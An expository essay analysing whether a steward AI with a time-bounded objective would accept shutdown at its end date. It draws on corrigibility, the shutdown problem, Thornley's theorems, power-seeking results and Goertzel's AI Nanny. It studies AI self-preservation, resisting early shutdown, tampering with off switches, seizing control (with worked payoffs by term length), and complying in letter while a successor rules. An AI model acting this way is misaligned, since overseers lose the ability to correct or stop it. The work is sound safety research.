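# Whether an AI with a Time-Bounded Objective Would Accept Its Own Scheduled Expiry

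## What does it mean for an AI's objective to have an end date?

A time-bounded objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that attaches no value to anything that happens after a set date. The idea comes up in proposals to give a very capable AI wide authority over human affairs for a fixed period, after which it must stop, as an elected official leaves at the end of a term. An AI that holds such authority for people's benefit is a steward, and its mandate is the authority together with the period for which it lasts. The proposals appeal mostly to people who suspect that humanity will need a powerful machine's help through some dangerous decades but do not want to live under it forever. All of them assume that the steward will stop on the last day, even though by then it may well be able to continue. Whether it would stop depends a good deal on the objective its builders gave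 it.

### A steward with fifty years

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an agent as a system that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition applies whether the system was built with neural networks or theorem provers. The agent's objective is whatever its choices aim at. Theorists usually write the objective as a score and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected score, meaning the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes.

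Suppose a government installs a steward at the start of year 1 and gives it a mandate of 50 years. The designers award it 1 point for each good year and nothing for a bad one. What makes a year good would take a long argument to settle, so let it be a year without famine, war or epidemic. Write g₁ for the point from year 1, g₂ for the point from year 2, and so on. The steward's objective is then

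U = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₅₀

The best possible score is 50, the end date T is the last day of year 50, and the sum has no term for year 51. "Time-bounded" means only that two possible histories of the world get the same score if they match up to T, however much they differ afterwards. For this steward, a history in which year 51 begins a golden age is worth the same as one in which it brings a famine, provided the first fifty years match. The sum also counts each year regardless of who governs. If people remove the steward in year 20 and manage well without it, years 21 to 50 still add their points to the score.

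### Why most goals give a reason to stay on

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a further goal, not for its own sake. For example, people usually buy a bus ticket because they want to get somewhere, not because they value the ticket. The worry about AI and shutdown is that continued operation may help achieve nearly every goal.

Omohundro's usual illustration is a chess-playing robot whose builders gave it no instinct for survival. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so any action that lets somebody turn it off scores very badly by the only standard it has. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional about chess and the off switch.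 Stuart Russell's version, in Scientific American, has a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to get rid of people who might interfere.

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score.
2. Some outcomes that lie in the future affect the score.
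3. The agent expects those outcomes to go better, by the standard of its objective, if it is still running.
4. So, other things being equal, actions that keep it running have a higher expected score than actions that let people switch it off.

The argument generalises because it doesn't depend on the details of chess or coffee. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) credit both Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the general claim that certain behaviours, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for almost any set of goals. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence, since agents with very different goals converge on the same means. It covers most goals, not all of them. The philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to investigate whether it is true at all, including for agents with randomly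 chosen desires.

For a time-bounded objective, steps 2 and 3 can both fail. According to a commentary on Bostrom from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, an agent's need to preserve itself depends heavily on its final goal. The coffee robot is a small example. The off switch threatens its score only until it has delivered the cup, provided its objective really covers nothing else.

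Suppose the steward believes that a year under its own care turns out good with probability 0.9, and a year under human government with probability 0.6. Each further year in charge is then worth 0.3 of a point to it. If its objective had no end date and it earned a point for every good year without limit, another century in charge would be worth 30 points at the close of year 50. The steward would then have reason to go to some trouble to get that century, unless resisting would spoil more good years than it saved. With an end date at year 50, the same century is worth nothing to it. But the time-bounded steward would still lose 0.3 × 40 = 12 points if it were shut down at the end of year 10. Even an end date that works exactly as intended removes only the reason to stay in charge after T, and does not weaken the reason to stay in charge before then.

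What a steward does about its expiry may depend partly on what it has reason to preserve. The IEET commentary reports Bostrom's view that keeping its final goal intact matters more to an AI than keeping itself intact. Software can copy itself, and Omohundro expected an incautiously built chess robot to break into other machines and do so there. If a copy or a delegate will carry on the work, the original has little to lose by stopping. A steward could therefore comply with the letter of its end date while a successor system continued its rule.

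The other refinement is that a very intelligent steward could understand that its makers meant it to stop and still not stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Let U be the agent's objective and U* the one its programmers meant to give it. If the agent learns of the difference, it still ranks its actions by U, and switching to U* usually scores worse by U. Knowing the difference gives it no reason to change, and may give it a reason to hide the difference from people who would correct it. So if the designers of the fifty-year steward mistakenly write a sum that runs past year 50, the steward's understanding of what they intended does not fix the mistake.

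### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent without these incentives, and they introduced the term "corrigible" for such an agent. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

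The shutdown problem, which concerns an agent with a button that tells it to stop, is a small, formal part of this question. Soares and colleagues ask for an objective that gives the agent reason to shut down if somebody presses the button, no reason to prevent or cause the pressing, and reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should do its normal job. Later work often reduces this to three conditions: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition excludes agents that are too weak to resist shutdown.

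The problem does not arise for weak systems, since it is easy to write a program that halts when a user presses a key. According to Soares and colleagues, it arises only once an agent has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of using it, or building other agents that have no shutdown button. They tried several objectives and found none that met all five demands, and later writers have proved theorems about why the demands are so hard to meet together.

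The list applies almost unchanged if a date, T, replaces the button. The steward should stop at T, not work to postpone it or bring it forward, leave no successor that ignores it, and govern well until then. A date is easier than a button in that nobody has to decide anything on the day, so if the date is truly fixed, the steward has no decision to influence. But it is also harder, because the steward knows fifty years in advance exactly when it will have to stop.

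### Three meanings of "expiry"

When people say that a temporary AI will expire at time T, they can mean at least three things: its score stops counting at T, people will switch it off at T, or stopping at T is one of its own goals. Although these features are easy to confuse, an AI can have any one of them without the others, as three versions of the fifty-year steward show.

The objective of the steward described above is a sum that ends with year 50. Nobody has arranged to cut the steward's power, and it earns nothing for stopping. Once year 51 begins, every option, including stopping, leaves its score unchanged, so the objective gives it no reason either to keep governing or to stop. If its routines for running the ministries are still active, it may well go on running them.

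If the steward's objective is instead the open-ended sum, its score has no end date, even if a team of operators is contracted to cut the power on the last night of year 50. The steward is then in the same position as the chess robot. It loses 0.3 of a point for each year after the shutdown, so the operators are an obstacle to a higher score.

The last version keeps the open-ended sum, removes the operators, and adds a bonus of 20 points if the steward shuts itself down on the final day of year 50. Stopping is now one of its goals. But if it expects to last another century, staying on is worth 30 points, so it forgoes the bonus. With a bonus of 40 it would stop, so whether a goal of stopping leads the steward to stop depends on how much its competing goals are worth.

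*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes one way to remove the conflict between an AI's goals and its shutdown, which is to make shutdown its only final goal. People would then have to arrange for the AI to do useful work before it shuts down.

A designer can combine the features. The steward's score could end at T, with a bonus for stopping and a team of operators in case of error. But the designer has to add each one separately, and any of them can fail on its own.

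### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The early proposal closest to a steward with an end date is the "AI Nanny" of AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) says he thinks the Singularity, the moment when machines far more intelligent than people begin to remake the world, is probably near and its outcome radically uncertain. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stays friendly to people. He therefore suggests first building a more modest AI to keep order while people work on that last problem. The name implies a temporary role, since a nanny leaves once the children have grown up.

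The "modest" superiority of Goertzel's nanny over humans would be roughly that of humans over apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge contingent of robots. Its explicit goals are to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it may be misreading its instructions. It also has a mandate to hand over control of the world to a smarter AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

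Of the three meanings, only the goal applies to the nanny's expiry. The mandates on disease and scarcity have no end date, so there is no sign that outcomes after two centuries stop counting toward its objective. Nobody can switch it off, either. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what happens if, shortly after the launch, someone spots a fatal flaw that people can no longer undo, and his whole answer is "Oops." The expiry therefore depends on one goal among several, and the essay doesn't specify how to weigh them if they conflict.

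The nanny's tasks of handing over to a better AI and suppressing threatening technologies do seem to conflict. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter called jimrandomh asked how the nanny could do both, since the better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and people would have to research and prototype it first. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested that Goertzel probably meant suppressing only unauthorised or unsupervised development. That helps, but it may leave the nanny supervising work on its own replacement, and it would be hard to tell excessive caution from reluctance to be replaced.

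The mandate's wording is also ambiguous. "Within 200 years" describes a deadline, which would allow a handover in year 20 if a suitable successor were found. Yet when an objector complains that a solution in year 20 would mean waiting another 180 years, Goertzel agrees and recommends patience, which treats the 200 years as a fixed term. A human reader can ignore the discrepancy, but an agent that acts on the text has to choose one reading.

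Goertzel calls Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but finds its arguments mainly evolutionary, applying to an AI that competes for survival against rivals of roughly equal power. The nanny would have no such rivals, and part of its job would be to prevent any from emerging for 200 years, so the premises would not hold. This objection answers part of Omohundro's case, because he does appeal to economic and evolutionary competition to explain why agents become more rational over time. He adds, though, that a self-improving AI would look for all its possible vulnerabilities, not just the ones that present competitors exploit. His argument about the off switch doesn't depend on competition at all. The chess robot could be the only machine on Earth and it still couldn't play chess after somebody turned it off. A nanny with no equals would have the same reason to stay on, and it would face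 fewer obstacles because no rival could stop it.

Goertzel has a stronger reply to the question of why the nanny would not simply decide to become a dictator. He says that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to swap them for others. Theorists of instrumental convergence would agree, since they also expect agents to keep their goals. But that stability would preserve a badly specified handover goal as well as a correct one. Goertzel grants that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and relies on the instruction to be open-minded. That instruction looked like a security hole to jimrandomh, because it is very hard to make a system open to good corrections without also making it open to bad ones.

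Goertzel says he has no idea what comes after the 200 years, and that this is the whole point of the delay, because two centuries of protected research would give people a much better idea of what is possible. If they still had no safe way forward, he sees an obvious option in launching the nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. Richard Kennaway, also in the LessWrong discussion, compared this to a political habit of renewing temporary measures. Britain's income tax was introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and still expires and is renewed every year, which happens without any machine misbehaving. Goertzel's journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), loosens the end date further. It describes a system that would either forestall the Singularity eternally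 or delay it until humanity better understands how to bring it about well, and somebody would have to judge when that second condition had been met.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the most damaging objection. They argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a fully friendly superhuman AI, which was the task the nanny was supposed to postpone. Several people in the LessWrong discussion had reached much the same view. One argued that a programmer who can write "what a strong majority of humans would oppose" into a machine has already solved the problem of stating human values. A ban on self-modification does not remove the difficulty either. As jimrandomh noted, a system whose code never changes can still drift as the world changes around the definitions it uses, and the meaning of "control of the world" may well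 change over two hundred years.

Goertzel found it wholly implausible that the nanny could be the harder of the two to build, and he has a point. It does not need to keep its goals stable through runaway self-improvement. Nor does it need a final answer to what humanity should become, since a mistake about that would last two centuries instead of forever. But most of this advantage depends on the nanny handing over control when the time comes.

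## Would an AI whose objective stops counting have any reason to stay on?

Suppose the designers have succeeded, and nothing after the end of year 50 affects the steward's score. The easiest way to work out how it would behave is to start with its last decision, which has no later ones to complicate it, and work back to its first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

In the simplest version, the steward is certain that every year under its care will be good and every year without it will be bad, so each year in charge is worth a full point. At the end of year 50 there are no more points to earn, and the steward gains nothing by staying and loses nothing by stopping. A year earlier, stopping would cost it 1 point, and a year before that, 2 points. If V(t) is the number of points it still expects at the end of year t, then

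V(50) = 0

V(t) = 1 + V(t + 1) = 50 − t

The steward loses 30 points if people stop it at the end of year 20 and nothing if they stop it at the end of year 50. It therefore has a strong reason to resist early shutdown, but that reason weakens by a point each year and is gone on the scheduled date.

The stakes look larger than they are because of the steward's certainty. At the earlier figure of 0.3 points for each year in charge, the steward loses only 9 points by stopping at the end of year 20. If people would govern just as well, it loses nothing. Its incentive to stay on depends on its opinion of whoever would replace it, and a steward that overrates itself will resist more than it should.

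None of this relies on the claim that most goals favour survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Gallow's argument that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. But if a particular goal needs a span of continued operation, an early shutdown makes the agent do worse by that goal. The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different doubt in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that real agents may have many goals at once, and that staying on could help with one while harming another, such as respect for what people want. That is right, and it limits what the steward's arithmetic can show about an AI with a messier set of goals. But a second goal would restrain the steward only if designers gave it enough weight, which in year 20 of the simplest version means more than 30 points.

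One benefit of the end date is that it discourages the steward from preparing to stay on. Suppose the steward could spend part of year 30 building a hidden data centre from which to carry on governing after year 50. It would rather not, because the work would take effort away from year 30 and add nothing to the sum. But its defences against early shutdown may still be in place on the last day. A steward that disables its off switch in year 10, to protect the 40 points still to come, has a disabled off switch in year 50 and no reason to repair it.

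### Thornley's First Theorem

The argument so far takes it for granted that an agent which prefers to stay on will do something about it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves this for a wide class of agents, including many that don't maximise a score. His agent has a shutdown button and three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it thinks people will press it with some probability g. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. Its choice affects nothing else about the future. The theorem has six conditions:

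- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to judge its present options.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't care if probability moves between prospects that it ranks as equal.
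- **Transitivity:** if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause the pressing if it prefers the button pressed. The core of the proof is that tampering makes the agent's preferred outcome more likely, which is an improvement by Better Chances, and the agent doesn't mind tampering.

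In year 20 the steward prefers, by 30 points, that the button stay unpressed, so it tampers if it meets the conditions. At the end of year 50 it has no preference, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will tamper. This reasoning holds however far ahead the agent looks, provided it looks at least one step ahead. The end date matters only because it removes the preference that would otherwise lead the agent to tamper.

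Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something foul it picks up on a walk but drops it when told to. He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may request a shutdown. The request could matter as evidence that something has gone wrong, in which case an agent that wants to avoid a catastrophe may expect better results from stopping. It could also matter to an agent that cares about human wishes. Such an agent would mind having defied a request, so it would fail the condition about tampering.

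This shows that a reasonably well-disposed agent might escape the theorem's conclusion, though the theorem still holds. It is less reassuring about an end date. If people ask the steward to stop in year 20, their request is informative because they did not have to make it. A scheduled expiry arrives however well or badly the steward has governed, so it is no evidence about the steward's performance. And if the score really ends at year 50, even a credible warning that the steward will ruin year 51 gives it no reason to stop. The only remaining reason would be respect for human wishes, which the designers would have to build in separately.

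Thorstad also limits his argument to cases where the AI would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thornley argues that it may be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but will not eat him. This is a fair reply to someone who fears extinction, but a steward could overstay without being nearly that dangerous. It might govern gently, believe that people would govern badly, and refuse to leave.

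Thornley doubts that designers could be confident of having trained the steward to dislike tampering. An AI that learns not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, make threats, build a decoy button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to resist an opportunity much larger than any it met in training. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. A steward whose objective is only a sum of good years clearly needs the training, because nothing in that sum counts against tampering.

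### Indifference is weaker than acceptance

A steward that accepted its expiry would teach officials how its systems work, hand over the passwords, close down its copies and stop. An indifferent steward has no reason to do any of these things, just as it has no reason to leave the granaries full. If preparing takes effort before the date, it even has a reason not to prepare. For example, if training successors in year 49 lowers the chance of a good year by 0.01, the steward loses 0.01 expected points and gains nothing.

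On the day itself, something other than the objective has to settle the tie, perhaps the order in which the software lists its options. The steward would have no motive to fight people who came to cut the power, which is a considerable improvement on the chess robot. But they would have to cut it themselves, with whatever access the steward had left them.

Indifference is also easily lost. Thornley's Second Theorem concerns agents that can compare any two prospects and whose preferences are transitive and don't depend on the other options available. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B, even a slight improvement to A makes it prefer the improved A to B. Thornley illustrates this with an AI that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long, and it may find from 0 to 5 facts in either case. If it always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent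 between a short run and a long one in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings. In the rest it has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the First Theorem it may act on that preference.

The fifty-year sum avoids much of this trouble, because a better year 51 doesn't add to the total and so can't break the tie. But this requires later years to have a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a mistake in the objective gives each later year a weight of 0.001. One more year is then worth a thousandth of a point, enough to break the tie but too little to justify much effort. A million more years are worth 1,000 points, against 50 for the whole mandate. A steward that believed it could last that long would give up all 50 points for anything better than a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

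*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* treats ties similarly in a model of an AI that chooses between confronting humans and cooperating with them indefinitely. When the two options have equal value, the 2026 paper calls the agent's position a knife-edge, which an infinitesimal change in either direction would resolve. Thornley distinguishes this indifference from a "preferential gap", a lack of preference that persists even when one option improves slightly. Some proposed remedies are designed to use such gaps, but an ordinary numerical score has none, since any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

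Discounting would shrink the error. An agent that discounts gives less weight to later rewards, usually by multiplying a reward's value by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 a year, the same million years at a weight of 0.001 are worth only about 0.1 points at the end of year 50. So a small leftover weight is most dangerous in an agent that discounts the future very little.

### How the length of the term affects seizing control

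The steward could act years before anyone tries to stop it, and seize enough control that nobody could stop it, overrule it or interfere with it. An end date makes this less attractive because the gains stop counting on the last day, but a long term still leaves plenty of time to benefit from them.

Let the score now measure how well each year goes, with 1 point for a year in which the steward keeps to its mandate. Suppose that seizing control takes 2 years, which score nothing because the steward neglects its work. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and each remaining year then scores 1.5, since no court or parliament can block the steward's plans. If it fails, people shut the steward down and the rest of the term scores nothing. Over a term of T years, the steward expects T points from keeping to its mandate and 0.9 × 1.5 × (T − 2) = 1.35(T − 2) points from trying to seize control.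 The attempt pays when

1.35(T − 2) > T

which means a term longer than about 7.7 years.

| Length of term | Expected score from keeping to the mandate | Expected score from trying to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 4.05 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10.8 |
| 50 years | 50 | 64.8 |
| 100 years | 100 | 132.3 |

The same calculation works partway through a term if T stands for the years remaining. A steward with a fifty-year term gains most by acting at once. Early in year 43, its remaining time falls below 7.7 years, and from then on it would rather serve out its mandate. The danger from a long term is therefore greatest near the start, though people may be watching for trouble at the end.

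The threshold depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile only in a term longer than 42 years, and below two-thirds it is never worthwhile. Better defences might therefore do more to discourage an attempt than a shorter term would. A faster seizure also lowers the threshold. If it took two weeks instead of two years, the attempt would be worthwhile in a term of only eight weeks, so a term that seems short to people may be long for a fast-acting AI.

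This calculation includes no penalty for seizing control itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks arguments of this sort often go wrong by leaving out such considerations. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. We can model a scruple by subtracting 15 points from the steward's score if it tries to seize control. Over fifty years, this penalty just outweighs the expected gain of 14.8, but over a hundred years the gain is 32.3 and the penalty is too small. Thorstad says his own scruples would not give way even for great gain, and an AI with scruples like that would be safe however long its term. But designers would have to be sure they had produced such scruples, and the longer the term, the greater the gain those scruples would have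 to withstand.

Discounting future rewards has an effect similar to that of a short term. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an agent that faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. If the agent keeps cooperating, a reward one step later is worth γ(1 − p) times as much to it, where γ is the discount factor. If p is 0.01 and the reward is 1 point per step, an agent with a γ of 0.99 expects about 50 points with the threat of shutdown and 100 without it, so it has much to gain by removing the threat. With a γ of 0.5, it expects about 1.98 points with the threat and 2 without it, so it has little to gain from confrontation. The model treats the decision as a single choice between confronting at the outset and never confronting, but with a fixed term the value of confronting also changes as the expiry date approaches.

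Thornley's Third Theorem generalizes the connection between patience and shutdown. An agent is patient, in his sense, to the extent that it will accept less now for more later. He shows that, given some further conditions on its preferences, a more patient agent will give up more at an earlier step to influence whether it shuts down at a later one. For example, one of his fact-finding agents would give up 50 facts at the first step to find 101 at the second. If it attaches no value to time spent shut down, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. He calls this worrying because an agent needs patience to be useful.

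The fifty-year steward values every year of its term equally but gives no weight to anything after the term ends. Swapping a good year 3 for a good year 40 leaves its total unchanged. The end date therefore does nothing to limit what it would sacrifice in year 5 for the sake of year 45.

### Power-seeking theorems and the end date

Designers may not know exactly which objective an AI has ended up with, so a separate line of research examines how many possible goals would give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best score the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In one small example, the rewards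 are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever and averages 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and comparing how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They prove that, by this measure, keeping options open does at least as well as closing them off at any rate of discounting, but only in environments that meet symmetry conditions that are hard to satisfy. Their result about shutdown covers many more environments but requires an agent that maximises its average reward over endless time, without discounting. Only where such an agent ends up affects that average. Shutdown is a single place to end up, and Pac-Man, for instance, has thousands of others, so most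 shuffled goals favour staying alive.

This result doesn't apply to the fifty-year steward, because an average over endless time gives no weight to the first fifty years, the only years the steward counts. Some of the reasoning still applies over a limited number of steps. In the small example, the agent in the two-state room would gain 2/3 − 1/6 × 3 = 1/6 of a point per step over the agent in the shutdown state. Its average advantage would be 5 points with 30 steps left and zero with none left.

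The shuffling also moves some of the steward's points to states after the end date, so many of the shuffled goals have no end date. The theorem therefore reveals little about a steward whose designers got the objective right. It is more useful as a warning about how many nearby objectives would give the steward a reason to stay.

Thorstad's working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) listed five challenges to results of this kind, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* presents three of them. One is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the road was not necessarily lucky to lack a robber's values. Another is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only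 count sheep. By the same counting argument, most goals should now favour Dreamland. Either designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The Dreamland argument is a persuasive objection to using the number of states to estimate how likely an AI is to resist. It doesn't affect the coffee robot's reason for staying on, which never depended on the number of states. Thorstad's remaining objection is that a tendency to avoid shutdown falls well short of a tendency to take over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with very little discounting would gather resources at others' expense. A steward starts with wide authority, so for it the gap between staying on and holding power is much smaller.

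Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to trained AIs. They assume that an AI learns a goal during training, and that every goal consistent with its training behaviour is equally likely. The AI then meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down for good and the others lead to states it never visited in training. If it can keep returning often enough to n of these states, then at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. With nine such states, at least 90 per cent of goals do.

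The proof starts with a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of the states the AI can return to. The AI can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly, so the new goal favours staying on. Each of the n states gives a different swap, and so another goal that favours staying on.

"Often enough" means that the expected number of visits is more than 1 after discounting, which is why the theorem needs an agent that cares about the future. Among states that the AI can reach and then stay in, only those one step away qualify when γ is 0.5. States up to 22 steps away qualify when γ is 0.9, and states up to 459 steps away qualify when it is 0.99. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, and no way back to any state that the AI saw in training.

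An end date replaces the discounted count with the plain number of visits the AI can make before that date. Suppose the AI could settle in any of nine states, the nearest one step away and the furthest nine. With ten steps left, it can spend at least two steps in any of them, so the guaranteed share of goals that favour staying on is still 90 per cent. With five steps left the share is 80 per cent, and with two it is 50. With one step left, the AI can't visit any state twice, and the guarantee disappears. Backward induction gave the same pattern for a known objective, with strong resistance early in the term and none at the end.

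Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he gives the example of finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You have probably never done so, but you know not to steal the snake, and the number of other terrible things you could do with it hardly affects how likely you are to behave badly. Current AI systems also learn general features such as theft and danger, so Thorstad argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

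He is right that this undermines the figure of n out of n + 1 as a forecast, and Krakovna and Kramar list random choice among the goals as a simplifying assumption they would like to see relaxed. But sensible generalisation requires training that favours the intended goal, and an end date is difficult to teach. Krakovna and Kramar describe an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training. A steward whose training runs all finish before the simulated end date would be in a similar position, because an objective that stops counting at year 50 and one that never stops would have earned it the same rewards.

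## Can an objective be written so that it really ends?

Suppose training gives the steward exactly the objective its designers write down. A capable optimiser could still comply with an objective like the fifty-year sum in ways its designers never meant, even though the sum seems to end because it has no term for year 51. The optimiser might put unlimited effort into a goal that looks small, find reasons to doubt that the last day has come, or technically stop while its helpers carry on.

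### A small goal can absorb unlimited effort

The usual example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until it floods the workshop. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines in his talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* that Mickey wrote the broom a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra buckets earn nothing once the cauldron is full, but the broom chooses its actions by expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when it is 99.9 per cent sure, it will use any spare water to become a little surer, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

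A deadline doesn't help much. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the broom until 1 pm and counts the cauldron as full at 90 per cent. A careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact, a principle known as Cromwell's rule, because its cameras or its memory might be faulty. So there can be an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

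P(full | π₁) < P(full | π₂) < P(full | π₃) < … < 1

The broom prefers each plan to the one before, up to the limit of its strength. The deadline restricts when it works but not how hard. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives his version, in which an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by making more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

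Now suppose the steward gets 1 point if a certain disease is extinct at T. By year 45 nobody has caught it for a decade, and the steward puts the probability of extinction at 0.999. Testing everyone on Earth once a week, and treating any case that turned up, would raise this to 0.9999, an expected gain of 0.0009 points. The steward orders the tests, because the score deducts nothing for the supplies, the staff time or the inconvenience to the public.

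Whether the testing stops at T depends on exactly what earns the point. Suppose it is the fact that the disease was extinct at T. Before T, a test is valuable because the steward can treat whatever the test finds. After T, a test can only tell the steward whether it has already succeeded. Say a final survey would detect a surviving outbreak nine times out of ten. With probability 0.0009 the survey finds one, and the steward learns that it scored 0. Otherwise its confidence rises to about 0.9999. The average of the two is

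0.0009 × 0 + 0.9991 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.999

which is where it started. The steward can expect to become more certain, but not to score more, so it has no reason to carry out the survey. The end date therefore does cure Bostrom's agent of checking its paperclips forever, provided that the score depends on how many paperclips there were at T.

This fix fails if the score depends on a verdict given after T. Designers might prefer a verdict because they can't program a computer to consult the facts directly, and the health statistics for year 50 will not come out until year 51. But if the steward earns its point when a commission certifies in year 52 that the disease was extinct at T, it has two more years to influence the commission. It could supply better evidence, or take over the laboratories and write the certificate itself. Designers could instead count only records that an outside body has received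 by T. That would remove the incentive to act after T, but not the incentive to falsify the records before then.

Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, uses "task" for the kind of goal people probably have in mind when they ask for a full cauldron. Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The broom's score meets the conditions on space and time but not the one on effort. Changing the score alone can't fix this, because the problem comes from maximising it. Arbital instead proposes changing the rule for choosing, so that the broom becomes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough, in this case at least 0.95. Once the broom has carried out such a plan, no further plan would satisfy the rule any better.

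Satisficing only partly fixes the problem for the steward. In the earlier calculation, the steward expects 50 points from keeping to its mandate for fifty years and 64.8 from trying to seize control, so a maximiser tries to seize control. A satisficer with a threshold of 48 finds both plans acceptable and has no reason to prefer either, so what it does may depend on which plan its search finds first. If ambitious designers set the threshold at 55, only the seizure attempt is acceptable. A threshold therefore makes the steward safer only if the designers know roughly how well an honest steward could do and set the threshold below that.

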